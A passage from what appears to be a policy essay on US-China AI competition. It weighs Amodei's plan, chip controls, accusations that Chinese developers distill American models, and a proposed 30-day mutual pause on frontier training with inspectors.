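Yet Amodei's plan may also need more time than the United States has. In September he wrote that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. A lead of three to seven months would be too short for that, so the United States would need either China's cooperation or a larger lead. Tighter chip controls might provide the larger lead, but they are the part of his plan that makes cooperation hardest for Beijing to accept.

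The distillation dispute adds further uncertainty. If American agencies are right that Chinese developers rely on the output of American models, Chinese progress would slow when American progress stopped, and Washington would lose less from a pause than Amodei fears. But China might catch up quickly if the accusations are groundless, as its commerce ministry says.

Washington could test some of this with a stop longer than a drill but shorter than Lifland's pause. For example, it could halt frontier training and automated AI research for 30 days, admit Chinese inspectors to a few sites, and offer to extend the stop only if China matched it. That would risk about a third of a three-month lead, enough to make the stop a meaningful signal. The president would also have to be willing to explain to voters why American companies had stopped while Chinese ones were still working.
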